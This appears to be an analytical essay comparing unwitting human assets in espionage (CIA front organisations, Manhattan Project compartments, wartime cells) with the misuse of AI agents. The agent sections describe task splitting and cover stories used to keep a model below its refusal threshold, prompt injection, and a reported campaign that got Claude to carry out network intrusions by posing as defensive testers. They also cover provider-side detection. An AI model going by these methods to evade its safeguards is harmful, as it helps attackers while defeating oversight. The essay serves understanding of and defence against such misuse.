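# Unwitting human assets in espionage and the misuse of AI agents

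## Unwitting helpers, cells and AI agents: the terms needed

An unwitting contributor is someone who helps a secret operation without knowing who is behind it, what it is for, or that it exists. Intelligence services have long relied on such people, and people who misuse AI systems now use software in a similar way. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and later said they had thought it was a prank for a video show. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that in 2025 a group it calls GTG-1002, and links to the Chinese state, got the company's Claude model to break into computer networks by presenting the work as defensive testing.

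In both cases an operator, the person or service that runs an operation and knows the whole plan, supplied a cover story, which is a false but plausible purpose for the task. It is harder to say how much further the similarity goes, partly because the two fields use the same words differently. An "agent" in computing is a program, but in espionage it is usually a person recruited by a service. The CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* defines one as "a person who spies on their own country". It is simplest to call the human a recruit or a contributor and keep "agent" for the program.

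### Three kinds of not knowing

Official definitions of "unwitting" differ slightly. *Counterintelligence Glossary* (2014), a compilation from American military and intelligence manuals, reproduces three of them. Two cover only people who do not know that the US government sponsors the activity. The third also covers people "unaware of the true nature of the activities being conducted". The same person could be unwitting under one manual and witting under another, so it helps to distinguish between the things a person may not know.

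Some unwitting helpers don't know who the sponsor is. A journalist may write for a political magazine, share its views and understand what the articles are for, but not know that a foreign intelligence service pays for the printing. Others don't know the purpose of their work. A photographer who takes pictures of a railway junction for what she believes is an insurance survey knows what she is photographing, but not that the pictures will go to saboteurs. A courier who thinks his parcel holds medicine when it holds a bomb is mistaken about the nature of the act itself, as the two women were if their account is true.

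The difference affects whether the contributor could ever find out. The journalist would discover nothing by rereading his articles, because the falsehood lies outside them. The courier could find out by opening the parcel. The photographer is in between, since her pictures are innocent but she might wonder why an insurer wants so many pictures of the signal boxes.

The distinction between knowing about an act and knowing its purpose or sponsor already appears in older professional vocabulary. The U.S. Senate committee under Frank Church, which investigated the American intelligence agencies, included a glossary in its 1976 report. The glossary defines an "interview" as gathering information from someone who knows they are giving it but often does not know the interviewer's real connection or purpose.

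"Witting" is best kept for people who know both the true sponsor and the true purpose. By that standard, a man who sells secrets to one country thinking he is helping another is unwitting, even though he knows he is committing espionage.

### What the operator can skip

Recruiting a witting source takes a long time. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, divides the work of a case officer, the intelligence officer who finds and runs sources, into five steps: spot, assess, develop, recruit and handle. Burkett (2013), in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, adds a sixth, in which the officer passes the source to a colleague or ends the relationship.

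Spotting means finding people who could meet a particular need for intelligence. In assessing, the officer works out whether such a person has the necessary access and begins to study their motives and weak points. Developing is the slow stage, in which the officer builds a relationship and tests whether the person would respond to a first small request. In recruitment proper, the officer asks and the person agrees. Handling covers the training, tasks, meetings and debriefings that follow.

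Most of this effort is needed because spying is risky. Burkett writes that a potential spy must come to believe that the likely benefits outweigh the likely risks, which are severe. If a security service catches an officer meeting a source, Mulligan writes, the source will at best go to prison. Officers who try to save time with a "cold pitch", an approach without prior development, rarely succeed. *Counterintelligence Glossary* quotes Michael Rochford, who headed the FBI's espionage section, as saying that 99.9 percent of people refuse. That number is surely a figure of speech, but it shows why officers usually develop a source before making a pitch.

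An unwitting contributor cannot weigh this risk, because he does not know about it. An ordinary job offer or a request for a favour therefore replaces the recruitment step, and development is mostly unnecessary too. Assessment only has to establish whether the person can do the task and is likely to ask awkward questions. Spotting is still needed, but the pool is often much larger, since the operator may need only somebody who can take a photograph or carry a bag. In Mulligan's example of how cheap this could become, an AI surveillance system that needs a piece of litter inspected advertises the job to people nearby for a small fee, and whoever takes it does not need to know why.

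The cycle is short when the contributor does not know the purpose or the nature of the act. If he is wrong only about the sponsor and knows that he is stealing secrets, the operator still has to persuade him to accept the danger, and so has to go through nearly the whole cycle.

Keeping a contributor unwitting has disadvantages. Burkett expects a recruited source to become more productive, because the officer can now ask directly for what he wants, and more cautious, because the officer trains him. An unwitting contributor gets neither the direct request nor the training. He may also tell anyone about his unusual job, since he has no reason to hide it. Handling him takes less work in most respects, but the officer has the added task of maintaining the cover story.

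The difference is also moral. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a study by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American research group, holds that ethical services may hide some things from a source but generally make sure the source understands the risks and is willing to bear them. An operator who uses people without their knowledge takes that choice away from them.

Someone can also start out unwittingly, by helping an acquaintance, and become a witting spy without a clear moment when that changed. Burkett describes officers who first ask for something trivial, such as an internal telephone directory, and then appeal to the person's wish to be consistent when they ask for more.

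### Fronts, false flags, cut-outs and cells

A front is an organisation that looks independent but serves a hidden sponsor. The Senate glossary gives two related CIA terms. "Proprietaries" are apparently private companies that an intelligence service sets up and controls. They can do real business and hire staff, who do genuine work for pay. "Notionals" exist only on paper, as the supposed employer of an officer or the supposed sponsor of an activity, and only have to survive an inquiry. The CIA calls preparing a cover to withstand such inquiries "backstopping".

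In the CIA glossary, "false flag" covers any deliberate misrepresentation of motives or identity, as well as operations that look like someone else's work. The term has a narrower meaning in recruitment, where the operator pretends to act for a different country, employer or cause, preferably one the recruit would be glad to help. A false flag misleads the recruit about who the sponsor is, whereas someone contributing through a front may not think of a sponsor at all.

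A cut-out is a go-between who keeps the operator and the contributor from knowing each other. If the police arrest either of them, that person cannot name the other. The Senate definition covers only persons, but the International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* allows a "mechanism or person", so a cut-out could be an anonymous account or a trusted friend.

Compartmentalisation applies the same idea to a whole operation by giving each participant only the knowledge that their task requires. A cell is a small group organised on this principle, whose members know their own task and one another but not the rest of the network. Secrets are also safer when fewer people read them. If every reader of a secret document leaks independently with probability p, the chance of at least one leak among k readers is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1 percent, this is about 10 percent for ten readers and 63 percent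 for a hundred. *Counterintelligence Glossary* quotes Richard Helms, a former CIA director, who thought it axiomatic that the probability of a leak grows "exponentially" with each additional reader. That overstates the growth a little, because each additional reader adds less to the probability than the one before, but the practical advice is still to limit the number of readers.

Members of a cell are not usually unwitting. A courier in a resistance movement knows he belongs to it, and the limits on his knowledge protect other people if he is caught. An unwitting contributor's ignorance also keeps him from refusing work he might turn down if he understood it. An operation that divides up knowledge may need only one of these effects.

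### What an AI agent is

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a browser, a code editor or an email account. The surrounding software gives the model a task. The model writes an action, the software performs it and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next action. SCSP similarly distinguishes agentic systems, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks, from earlier systems, which only provided outputs.

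One run of this loop is a session. When people say that an agent "sees" or "knows" something in a session, they generally mean that it is in the model's input or follows from its training. The input typically holds standing instructions from the company that built the product, the user's request, any files the user supplies, and the results of the agent's actions. The user's identity appears there only as a claim. If a user writes that he works for a security firm, the agent can check this only as far as its tools allow.

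Someone may also hide commands in a web page or document that the agent will read, so that it serves that person instead of its user. These are planted instructions, which engineers usually call prompt injection.

By default the agent carries nothing from one session to the next, because a session does not alter the underlying model. The surrounding software can change this by saving notes and putting them into the input of a later session. SCSP describes an AI case officer that never forgets a detail of past conversations, and such a system would have a store of records attached to it. Anthropic found that Claude kept its working context across sessions over several days of the GTG-1002 campaign, and that files of notes let the work resume after interruptions. An operator who manages the notes therefore chooses how much each session has to work with.

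Developers give models safety training, a further round of training that teaches them to help with legitimate requests and decline harmful ones. A refusal is an answer in which the model declines a request. The model decides whether to refuse based on the text of the session. This is a serious limitation in fields like computer security, where a network's owner and an intruder may want the same test run with the same commands. Their requests differ in who is asking and why, and the agent has to take much of that on trust.

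The provider, meaning the company that runs the model, is better placed to detect misuse because requests and answers pass through its computers. Within the limits set by its contracts and privacy rules, it can log what each account sent, what came back, and when. It can also scan this traffic for signs of misuse with programs called classifiers, and it can close accounts. Some evidence appears only when many requests are examined together. Anthropic inferred from the volume and pace of requests, several per second at the peak, that Claude was doing most of the work without a human at the keyboard.

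Anthropic acknowledges, however, that it can see only how an operator uses Claude, not what the same operator does with another company's model. If a developer publishes a model for download, users can run it on their own machines, and there may then be no provider with logs.

### A plan in parts

Let T be the operator's whole plan, made up of parts c₁, c₂, …, cₙ. Each worker, human or machine, sees one part, and only the operator sees all of T.

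Let h(x) be how harmful a task x looks to a worker who sees only x, and suppose the worker refuses when h(x) reaches θ. Dividing a plan T into parts cᵢ avoids refusal if h(cᵢ) is below θ for every part, although h(T) is above it. This is task splitting, which the research literature calls a "decomposition attack". A cover story can leave the task whole and lower h by changing what the worker believes the task is for. An operator can use both at once, as GTG-1002 did.

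The notation simplifies real operations. Parts are rarely independent. If c₂ needs the result of c₁, somebody has to carry that result across, which may leave traces. Some plans also contain a step that looks harmful however the operator divides them, so splitting alone cannot succeed for those plans. The operator also doesn't have to be entirely human. According to Anthropic, Claude itself broke the attacks in the GTG-1002 campaign into tasks for other copies of Claude, so at least one copy probably had more of T in its input than "each worker sees one part" suggests.

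### When a human case predicts a machine one

An analogy supports a prediction when the two cases share the features that produce the result. Other resemblances, however striking, add nothing.

A person who sees only c₃ often cannot work out T because the necessary information is missing. An AI agent with the same c₃ would lack the same information, so it should have similar difficulty. Burkett also notes that many spies burn out or break down under the strain of a double life. They do so because of fear and fatigue over months or years, so it would be a mistake to predict from this that an AI agent will falter in the same way.

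Harder cases fall between these. A captured cell member cannot betray people he has never heard of, which protects the others because no one within the captors' reach has all the names. Each session of an agent may have just as little information about the rest of the operation. But if every session ran through the same provider, that company's logs may contain all the parts, and the prediction that the rest of the operation stays safe could fail.

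## Front organisations and false flags, 1947–1989

The US National Student Association, founded in 1947, was a federation of American student governments that elected its officers every summer and sent delegates to student meetings abroad. The CIA paid for most of its foreign programme from the early 1950s until 1967, and very few of its members knew.

The arrangement is unusually well documented. The Senate committee under Frank Church examined it in 1975 and 1976, and Warner, a historian on the CIA's staff, went back over the files in the 1990s. He wrote *Three Case Studies of the CIA's Covert Support of American Anti-Communist Groups* (1999) for readers with security clearances, and the government declassified much of it only in 2023. Warner judges the agency favourably but often quotes evidence that reflects badly on it, which is a reason to trust that evidence.

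### How the money travelled

After 1945 the Soviet Union took the lead in organising the world's students, through the International Union of Students in Prague. American students who wanted to compete could not afford the conferences. According to the U.S. Senate report, the State Department and Congress both refused to pay, and in 1952 the State Department sent the Association's officers to the CIA. *Spying on Students* (Rohde, 2015), a review of Karen Paget's history of the affair, counts 17 years of secret use by the CIA before the exposure in 1967, which would put the start around 1950.

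In the earliest subsidies to private groups, a case officer sometimes handed over the money and said it came from an "anonymous donor". This stopped working when the sums grew too large to pass as one person's gift. According to Warner's chapter on the funding, *Trial and Error*, the CIA then set up dummy foundations, some of them little more than a name and a lawyer's office. A dummy foundation gave money to a genuine one, which then made a grant to the group the CIA wanted to support.

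In 1964, for example, the Price Fund of New York, a dummy fund, gave $6,000 to the Sidney and Esther Rabb Charitable Foundation. The CIA history records that the Rabb foundation gave the Association $6,000 in the same year to pay off a debt. Anyone at the Association who opened the Rabb foundation's letter would have seen nothing false in it, because both the foundation and the grant were real.

Genuine foundations worked as cut-outs, but their good reputation mattered just as much. A 1966 CIA study, which the Senate committee quotes, concluded that genuine foundations were the best cover for membership organisations, because such organisations had to convince "their own unwitting members" as well as hostile critics that their income was respectable.

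The committee also examined 700 grants of more than $10,000 that 164 foundations made between 1963 and 1966, excluding the three largest American foundations, Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie. At least 108 of the grants, about 15 percent, contained CIA money. The share was nearly half among grants for international activities and more than a third among those in the physical, life and social sciences.

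The Congress for Cultural Freedom drew on the same network. It was an association of anti-communist writers and scholars with its office in Paris, national committees in 19 countries by 1960, and several magazines, of which the London monthly *Encounter* was the best known. The Congress's apparent patron was the Farfield Foundation, under the wealthy Julius Fleischmann. Irving Kristol, an early co-editor of *Encounter*, explained in a 1967 letter, which the CIA history reprints, why he had found this convincing. Fleischmann was highly visible, "yacht and all", the other trustees were plainly rich, the foundation also supported a Shakespeare festival, and the magazine lost only about $40,000 a year. Fleischmann could easily have covered that loss himself, so the funding needed little further explanation.

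### Who was told, and what the others believed

Under the agreement with the CIA, only the Association's president and its vice president for international affairs were to know. Both jobs changed hands at the annual elections, so each year the CIA secretly briefed the winners and obtained a secrecy agreement from them.

Elections made the secret harder to keep because new officers had to be told it. Two a year from 1952 to 1967 comes to about thirty people. If each had a 1 percent chance of talking, the leak formula given earlier puts the chance that at least one would talk at about 26 percent. But the formula wrongly assumes that the thirty were all alike and behaved independently. The early officers shared the CIA's view of the Cold War and often recommended their successors. After about 1963, new officers increasingly did not share that view, so the risk of a leak rose for all of them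 together.

The witting officers also had to maintain the cover story. In *The Secret Alliance*, the CIA's chapter on the Association, Warner describes vice presidents who regularly had to explain how a student group could afford representatives overseas and why such generous foundations would not pay for anything at home. Everyone else was left to believe that private charities funded the foreign programme because they liked it.

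Some members noticed that something was wrong without knowing what. Tom Hayden, later a leader of the radical group Students for a Democratic Society, recalled in ZNetwork's *The CIA's Student Activism Phase* that he had campaigned against a "secret elite" which he accused of running the Association's convention. According to the CIA history, members of Hayden's group later studied the Association's annual reports and publicly concluded that it must be taking government money, which the students would not have learned from their own work.

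Michael Josselson, who worked for the CIA, was the key witting person in the Congress for Cultural Freedom. He shaped the plan for its founding conference in Berlin in 1950 and then managed its Paris office. In 1952 the CIA also briefed Sidney Hook, a philosopher who led the American branch. Most of the writers Josselson put on platforms did not know the CIA was involved. In 1957 the Congress helped send a group that included John Steinbeck and Ralph Ellison to a writers' conference in Tokyo, and it later took credit for making Japanese intellectuals less neutral. Warner thinks unwitting Americans were effective because their support for the cause seemed spontaneous. Most of it was, and the CIA had only arranged for more people to hear it.

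The drawback was that nobody could give these people orders. The American branch quarrelled in public about Senator Joseph McCarthy, the anti-communist campaigner, which the CIA had hoped to avoid, and the agency eventually stopped funding it. Richard Helms, by then a former director of the CIA, told the Church committee in 1975 that traditional officers looked down on this kind of work because they believed you cannot rely on an agent "unless you own him body and soul". The committee's figures for the mid-1970s fit that attitude. The CIA was then using several hundred American academics who knew about the relationship, and only a "few score" who did not, for what the committee called minor activities.

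### Scientists who did not know the sponsor

Harold Wolff, a medical professor at Cornell University, was already studying brainwashing with CIA money when he incorporated the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology in 1955, with himself as president. The CIA could then pay other researchers through the Society, according to John Marks's history of the programme, which the Schaffer Library reproduces. The Society separated legally from Cornell in 1957 and closed in 1965, according to Powerbase's *Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology*.

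Two of its grantees, Alan Howard and Robert Scott, studied how people in different cultures experience stress and bereavement, and published a model in which isolation from normal social contact causes extreme discomfort. This is ordinary social science, but it is also of obvious interest to interrogators who isolate prisoners. Howard and Scott knew what they were studying but had no way to see what else it might be used for. LSE's *Book Review* (2016), on a book by the anthropologist David Price, calls both men unwitting.

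How much such work contributed is less clear. Price writes in *Buying a piece of anthropology* that the CIA's research programmes on coercion supplied the basic research for its 1963 interrogation manual. The LSE review dates Howard and Scott's grant to 1965. If that date is right, the grant came too late for the manual, and if the CIA used their model at all, it did so in some other way.

Marks reports that Wolff also offered the CIA unwitting Cornell patients as subjects for brainwashing experiments, provided that nobody got hurt. The patients had much more to lose than a researcher's reputation, and they would not have agreed to anything, whereas the scientists who took the Society's grants had at least agreed to do the research.

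### The students' union in Prague

The International Union of Students is the natural Soviet comparison, though most of this account comes from American officials, who were its rivals. Its members were national student unions, and a Soviet-led group controlled its leadership. Its first Soviet vice president, Alexander Shelepin, later became head of the KGB. At a congress in Sofia in 1964, however, an alliance of Chinese and East European delegates almost took the leadership from the Soviet group.

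The two superpowers seem to have spent similar amounts. A US congressional estimate from 1980, which Warner considers perhaps the most accurate, put the spending of the Union and its sister youth federation at about $2.5 million a year. The CIA budgeted over $3 million for youth and student programmes in fiscal year 1967. The Association received about $3.5 million over the whole period.

The sponsors differed more in how well they hid their involvement. The State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts*, which gave American embassies a defence of the student subsidies, said that people generally knew who paid for delegations from totalitarian countries. Few delegates in Prague can have believed that the Union was free of Soviet influence.

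This probably helped the Union to survive, since exposure does less harm to a front whose sponsor is already widely known. The International Student Conference, the Western body that the CIA had backed through the Association, fell apart in 1969, two years after the exposure. The Union remained strong into the 1980s, and its serious trouble came in 1991, when the new democratic government of Czechoslovakia moved to expel it. Exposure does not fully explain the Conference's collapse, however, because it had been losing Third World members since at least 1962, when 27 delegations walked out of a meeting in Quebec.

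### How the American fronts came apart

A tax form exposed much of the secret funding behind front organisations. In 1957 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, began to require tax-exempt foundations to file Form 990-A. The form had a confidential part listing the gifts a foundation had received and a public part listing the grants it had made. Accountants often attached both lists to the public part, and clerks then filed both where anyone could read them. The misfiled pages showed who was behind a respectable name, which is also what an AI provider hopes to learn when it checks a customer's identity.

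The first public exposure came from Congressman Wright Patman, who was investigating tax abuse by foundations. In August 1964 the IRS told him in confidence that one of his targets, the J. M. Kaplan Fund, had passed money for the CIA. Patman asked the agency for details, which it promised but never supplied. On 31 August he lost patience and named the Kaplan Fund in an open hearing, along with eight dummy foundations that had paid into it. CounterPunch's *Fragments of Sol Chaneles' Lost Manuscript on CIA Book Publishing Operations* (2020) lists the Borden Trust and the Beacon Fund among the eight.

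The CIA persuaded Patman to say no more. Two major newspapers carried the story, but it drew little public response, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Secret CIA Funding of Private Foundations Revealed, But No Outrage Follows*. One senior CIA officer concluded that the agency should keep using foundations as cover, and do so "more professionally and extensively".

The CIA stopped using the eight dummy foundations too late. Their names were already in the misfiled tax papers of genuine foundations, beside the names of groups that the CIA was still paying. An internal study in October 1966 found that CIA grants were also easy to pick out because they were unusually large and concentrated in the small field of international activities. In the network as a whole, "every grant led to every other". Warner adds that the agency had divided knowledge of the network among so many offices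 that none of them understood the danger in time. Elaborate cover left paperwork, and he writes that the safest operations were, ironically, those that had made little effort at cover and simply gave cash to individuals.

The insider was Michael Wood, who raised funds for the Association and could not understand why he was not allowed to do it properly. In March 1966 he threatened to resign unless he got more responsibility. The Association's president, Philip Sherburne, wanted to end its connection with the CIA, and he told Wood about it over lunch. Wood lost his job in budget cuts that autumn and took a 50-page memorandum to *Ramparts*, a radical magazine in California. *Ramparts* later presented this as an act of conscience, while the CIA history attributes it to a desire for revenge on the people who had fired him. He may have had both motives, and the memorandum was accurate in either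 case.

Besides relying on Wood, the magazine's reporters found that four of Patman's eight dummies had given money to two Boston foundations, which shared an address and had both made grants to the Association. The reporters then looked for gifts and grants of the same size. One such pair was the $6,000 that passed through the Rabb foundation. In another, the Rabb foundation received $15,000 from one of the two Boston foundations and passed it on to the Farfield Foundation.

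On 13 February 1967, shortly before the article appeared, the Association's new president, Eugene Groves, confirmed the story to *The New York Times*. The State Department admitted it the next day. Starting from this confirmed case, reporters traced CIA money to dozens of other organisations in less than a week. In March a committee under Nicholas Katzenbach, a senior State Department official, recommended that no federal agency should secretly fund American educational or voluntary organisations, and President Johnson accepted the recommendation.

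Rumours about the Congress for Cultural Freedom's money went back to 1950, and in April 1966 *The New York Times* linked the Congress to the CIA. The *Ramparts* article connected it to the funding network, and in May 1967 Thomas Braden, the former head of the CIA division responsible, wrote in a magazine that the agency had placed agents in the Congress and at *Encounter*. Warner concludes that no prominent figure came to much harm, but he reports that less prominent people fared worse. Ugandan authorities jailed the editor of an affiliated journal as a CIA agent, and somebody firebombed the house of another editor in Japan.

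The Human Ecology story came out later, in the 1970s, when Marks pieced it together from records that the CIA had to release under freedom of information law.

Counterintelligence officers played little part in exposing these fronts. The CIA's counterintelligence staff instead worked with the FBI to find out whether foreigners were behind *Ramparts*. An editor of the magazine visited the International Union of Students in Prague during the investigation. Warner presumes that the Union helped if it could, but the editor denied that it had steered him. These fronts operated inside the country that sponsored them, where the security services had no reason to hunt for them, so the record does not show that counterintelligence cannot find fronts. Only tax officials, legislators, reporters and unhappy employees were left to expose them. A hostile state's front faces all of those and a security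 service too, and some that a security service found quietly may never have become public.

### The interpreter who thought she was helping Denmark

Markus Wolf, who ran foreign intelligence for the Stasi, East Germany's security service, described a false-flag recruitment in his memoir. One of his men became the lover of a West German interpreter and persuaded her that he worked for Denmark. Denmark was West Germany's ally, so giving him information would have seemed a minor disloyalty, or perhaps none.

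A secretary recruited by Wolf's service still knew that she was passing on secrets, so her recruiter needed a love affair to persuade her, whereas a front organisation only had to look legitimate. According to the NZ Herald, the service looked for secretaries, telephonists and filing clerks, often single or unhappily married, and chose the men who would seduce them more for being likeable and perceptive than for their looks.

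The Danish story comes from Wolf himself, who is not a neutral witness. University of Nebraska Press' *Cold War Spy Stories from Eastern Europe* (2019) criticises him for leaving out how the service trained these men and had them target lonely women. It also objects to his amusement at a sham wedding, in which an officer posed as a priest for a strict Catholic who felt guilty about living with her lover. These criticisms concern Wolf's omissions and tone, and do not show that he made things up. Still, his account deserves less weight than a case that reached a court.

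The CIA's *Romeo Spies* describes a translator and interpreter at the American embassy in West Germany who met a man by the Rhine in July 1977. He said he was a scientist at a research company devoted to world peace, and they were engaged within three months. For 12 years she met him about once a month and gave him thousands of secret documents, apparently without ever asking what he did with them. Neither her behaviour nor the missing secrets gave her away. A Stasi defector betrayed them both in 1991, and she stood trial in 1996.

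The archives did the same on a larger scale after East Germany collapsed. The service's index of persons, part of the Rosenholz files, has 293,000 cards, according to *The “Rosenholz-Archives” Myth and Reality* (2012), and the part now in the German Stasi archive lists 133,000 West Germans. Many of those people were only of interest to the service, so a card does not prove that someone was a spy, let alone a witting one. The files are also useful for checking memoirs. The historian Müller-Enbergs notes that two desks of the service could each run a source in the same target without either desk's head knowing about the other's source, so even an honest officer's recollections may be badly incomplete.

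### How unwitting were they?

After an exposure, almost everyone involved has a reason to say they did not know, and the sponsor has a reason to say that few people did. The State Department's telegram assured embassies that very few Association officials had known of the support, so there was no need to suspect every American who had been active in student affairs.

The ordinary student members probably did not know about the CIA's involvement, since the people who did were under agreements to keep it secret. But twelve former presidents of the organisation signed a public letter in 1967 saying that they had worked with the CIA knowingly, and they told reporters that they did not regret it.

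The intellectuals of the Congress for Cultural Freedom are harder to classify, and Warner calls them "technically unwitting". Walter Laqueur, who co-edited one of its journals, recalled that he did not know, "nor did I try very hard to find out". Norman Podhoretz, who was considered for an editorship at *Encounter* in 1958, had heard the rumours, as he said everyone had. He thought them a romantic fantasy, saw no point in asking people who would have to deny them, and admitted that he might have taken the job anyway. These statements are more believable than a plain denial because they reflect badly on the men who made them. Kristol, by contrast, did not believe the CIA was involved because he thought it only did espionage, and he could not imagine that John Foster Dulles, the conservative secretary of state, would pay for social democrats.

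Hook's case looks different, because he must have known that the CIA was involved. The CIA history records that two of the agency's men travelled to New York in 1952 to brief him on its interest. He may still have believed what he was told about one gift. Once, when the American branch was nearly bankrupt, its chairman, Norman Thomas, announced that he would have to "phone Allen", meaning Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. Thomas later told Hook that Dulles was an old friend who had merely arranged some private money, and Hook afterwards claimed to have believed this.

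The operator needed to deceive people only if they would have refused to help had they known the truth. If they would have carried on anyway, as Podhoretz thought he might, their ignorance mainly protected everyone's reputation. Howard and Scott may well be among those who would have refused. Many of the Congress's writers would have carried on, and in their case the secret was kept partly by people who had decided not to ask.

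## Cells and compartments, 1940–1990

During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium for its first atomic bomb at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Most of the workers did not know what they were making, because the army had compartmentalised the whole Manhattan Project. A worker at Oak Ridge could lose her job for asking what the plant was for, whereas some of the writers in the Congress for Cultural Freedom preferred not to ask who was funding it.

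### What the operators at Oak Ridge did not know

The Y-12 plant used machines called calutrons to separate the rare, explosive form of uranium from the common one. A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so they land in a different collector. From 1943 to 1945, young women, most just out of high school, watched the meters on the control panels and turned knobs to keep the needles in range. One of them, Gladys Owens, remembered a manager saying that he could train them to do the job but could not tell them what the job was.

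The women knew they were doing war work for their own government, but not what the work was for. Probably few would have refused had they known. The army kept the purpose from them because Y-12 employed more than 20,000 people at its peak, and anyone who knew might have repeated it.

Their ignorance did not slow the work. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer responsible for Oak Ridge, bet the physicist Ernest Lawrence that the operators would produce more than Lawrence's scientists on the same machines, and won. Nichols thought the scientists lost time investigating every small flicker on the dials, while the operators simply corrected it.

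The secrecy did make the Oak Ridge plant more dangerous. If enough enriched uranium collects in one place, especially in water, it can start a chain reaction, and people who don't know this won't think to keep the containers apart. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, recalled that a visiting colleague found Oak Ridge staff planning to store the purified material that way. The army let Feynman explain the physics to them only after he warned, on the instructions of the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, that Los Alamos could not otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety.

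Feynman also told of a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. Then Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, and they began to work nights, invented better methods and finished nine problems in the next three months. Feynman was a practised storyteller, and he had also taken charge of the group, so the ninefold improvement does not reliably show how much secrecy had slowed the work. The calutron operators did not need to know the purpose of their work, because a needle out of range had one correct response, which a supervisor could teach in advance. The soldiers gained from knowing because their calculations could be improved, but only by somebody who understood what they were for.

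Dividing a plan therefore moves work from the people who carry it out to the people who design it. Whoever writes the instructions for each part has to foresee the problems that an informed worker would have noticed and dealt with.

### Where the Soviet sources sat

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted strict compartments at Los Alamos too. Oppenheimer argued that physicists could not design a bomb that way and held a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff discussed problems from across the laboratory. Two of the Soviet Union's best sources were physicists there: Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team, and Theodore Hall, who had arrived at 18.

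Oak Ridge also had a Soviet source, George Koval, whom Soviet military intelligence had trained before the US Army drafted him. Work at the plant was divided into compartments, but Koval had one of the few jobs that crossed them, measuring radiation in many of the buildings.

Another possible explanation for this pattern is that Soviet officers looked for people who knew a lot and ignored people who read dials. That would also be a success for compartmentalisation, since a calutron operator would have had little worth stealing. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos who made parts for the bomb's explosive system, had a narrow view of the project and knew less about the purpose of his work than the Soviet network did. He later testified that he learned the project was building an atomic bomb from his wife, who had heard it from his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, a recruiter for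 Soviet intelligence.

### The Red Orchestra

"Red Orchestra" was the German name for a loose collection of anti-Nazi groups and Soviet intelligence networks. A Berlin circle around Harro Schulze-Boysen, an air force officer, and Arvid Harnack, an economics official, gave information to Moscow. Soviet military intelligence ran a separate group in Brussels.

After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Moscow lost radio contact with its group in Berlin. To find out why, it radioed Anatoly Gurevich, a Soviet officer in Brussels, later that year and told him to visit the group. Gurevich did not know the members, so the message gave their addresses.

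The German radio counterintelligence service recorded the message but could not decipher it. On 12 December 1941 it raided the Brussels house from which the group was transmitting and captured, among others, the housekeeper, Rita Arnould. She remembered some of the books in the house, and one of them was the key to the cipher. A team under the mathematician Wilhelm Vauck deciphered the message in July 1942. The Gestapo watched the addresses for some weeks and arrested Schulze-Boysen on 31 August. More than a hundred arrests followed, and Nazi courts had about fifty people executed.

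One of Schulze-Boysen's friends, 19-year-old Horst Heilmann, worked in the German deciphering department. He found out about the message only at the end of August and could not warn the group in time.

Keeping the Brussels and Berlin groups ignorant of each other had protected both. But it also meant that nobody nearby could repair the link to Berlin when it broke, so Moscow had to send the missing information through a channel that the Germans were recording. The Germans read what they had recorded several months later. Similarly, an AI provider that keeps its logs can go back to an agent's session that looked meaningless at the time.

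### Prosper

The Special Operations Executive (SOE), Britain's wartime organisation for sabotage and resistance, tried to build its French networks from small teams, typically an organiser, a courier and a radio operator. Francis Suttill, code-named Prosper, began with a team like this in Paris in the autumn of 1942. By the following June his network stretched from the Ardennes towards the Atlantic and had about 30 SOE agents and hundreds of French helpers.

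The network had grown faster than its supply of radio operators. One of them, Jack Agazarian, sent messages for about two dozen agents, including members of other networks, and each of them needed a way to reach him. Agents also met and left messages at the Paris flat of Germaine Tambour. She had belonged to an older resistance network called Carte, and German intelligence had stolen a list of Carte's supporters from a courier on a train. The Germans arrested her in April 1943.

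On 21 June the Germans stopped Pierre Culioli, who led an attached group south of Paris, in a car with two newly landed agents. The car contained radio parts and messages for other members of the network. Within three days the Germans had also arrested Suttill, his courier Andrée Borrel and his radio operator Gilbert Norman. Hundreds of arrests followed. Some survivors alleged that Norman had agreed to help the Germans find people and weapons in return for a promise to spare lives. When the Germans transmitted on his radio, they left out one of the checks that proved a message was genuine, and London told Norman off for forgetting it.

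Historians still disagree about how much of this was treachery. Henri Déricourt, who organised SOE's secret flights into France, had shown agents' mail to German intelligence, and some accounts blame him for the whole collapse, though a French court acquitted him in 1948. Whether or not he caused the whole collapse, the Germans got in through a service that the cells shared. Déricourt could do so much damage only because several networks used the same flights and trusted him with their letters.

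### Harry Gold's two sources

Harry Gold, a chemist from Philadelphia, was the cut-out between Fuchs and Soviet intelligence. Fuchs knew him only as "Raymond". In June 1945 Gold was about to travel to New Mexico to meet Fuchs when his Soviet superior told him to call on Greenglass, a soldier in Albuquerque, as well. Gold later testified that he had objected to combining the errands, and that the officer had overruled him because nobody else could go. Gold saw Fuchs in Santa Fe, then went on to Albuquerque, where he identified himself to Greenglass with half of a Jell-O box that matched the half Greenglass had.

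Meanwhile, American codebreakers were working on Soviet cables in a project later called Venona. The Soviet service enciphered its cables with one-time pads, pages of random numbers that make a message unreadable to outsiders if each page is used only once. But the people who printed them had duplicated some pages, and the codebreakers slowly recovered parts of the text by comparing messages that shared a page. In 1949 they read enough of a wartime cable to show that someone on the British team had supplied a secret report. The evidence pointed to Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950.

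Fuchs could describe "Raymond" but not name him. The FBI already had Gold on a list of suspects from an earlier inquiry. In May 1950 agents searched his house and found a map of Santa Fe, although he had told them he had never been in the West. He confessed and described the soldier in Albuquerque. Greenglass confessed in June and named Rosenberg. The government executed Rosenberg and his wife, Ethel, in 1953.

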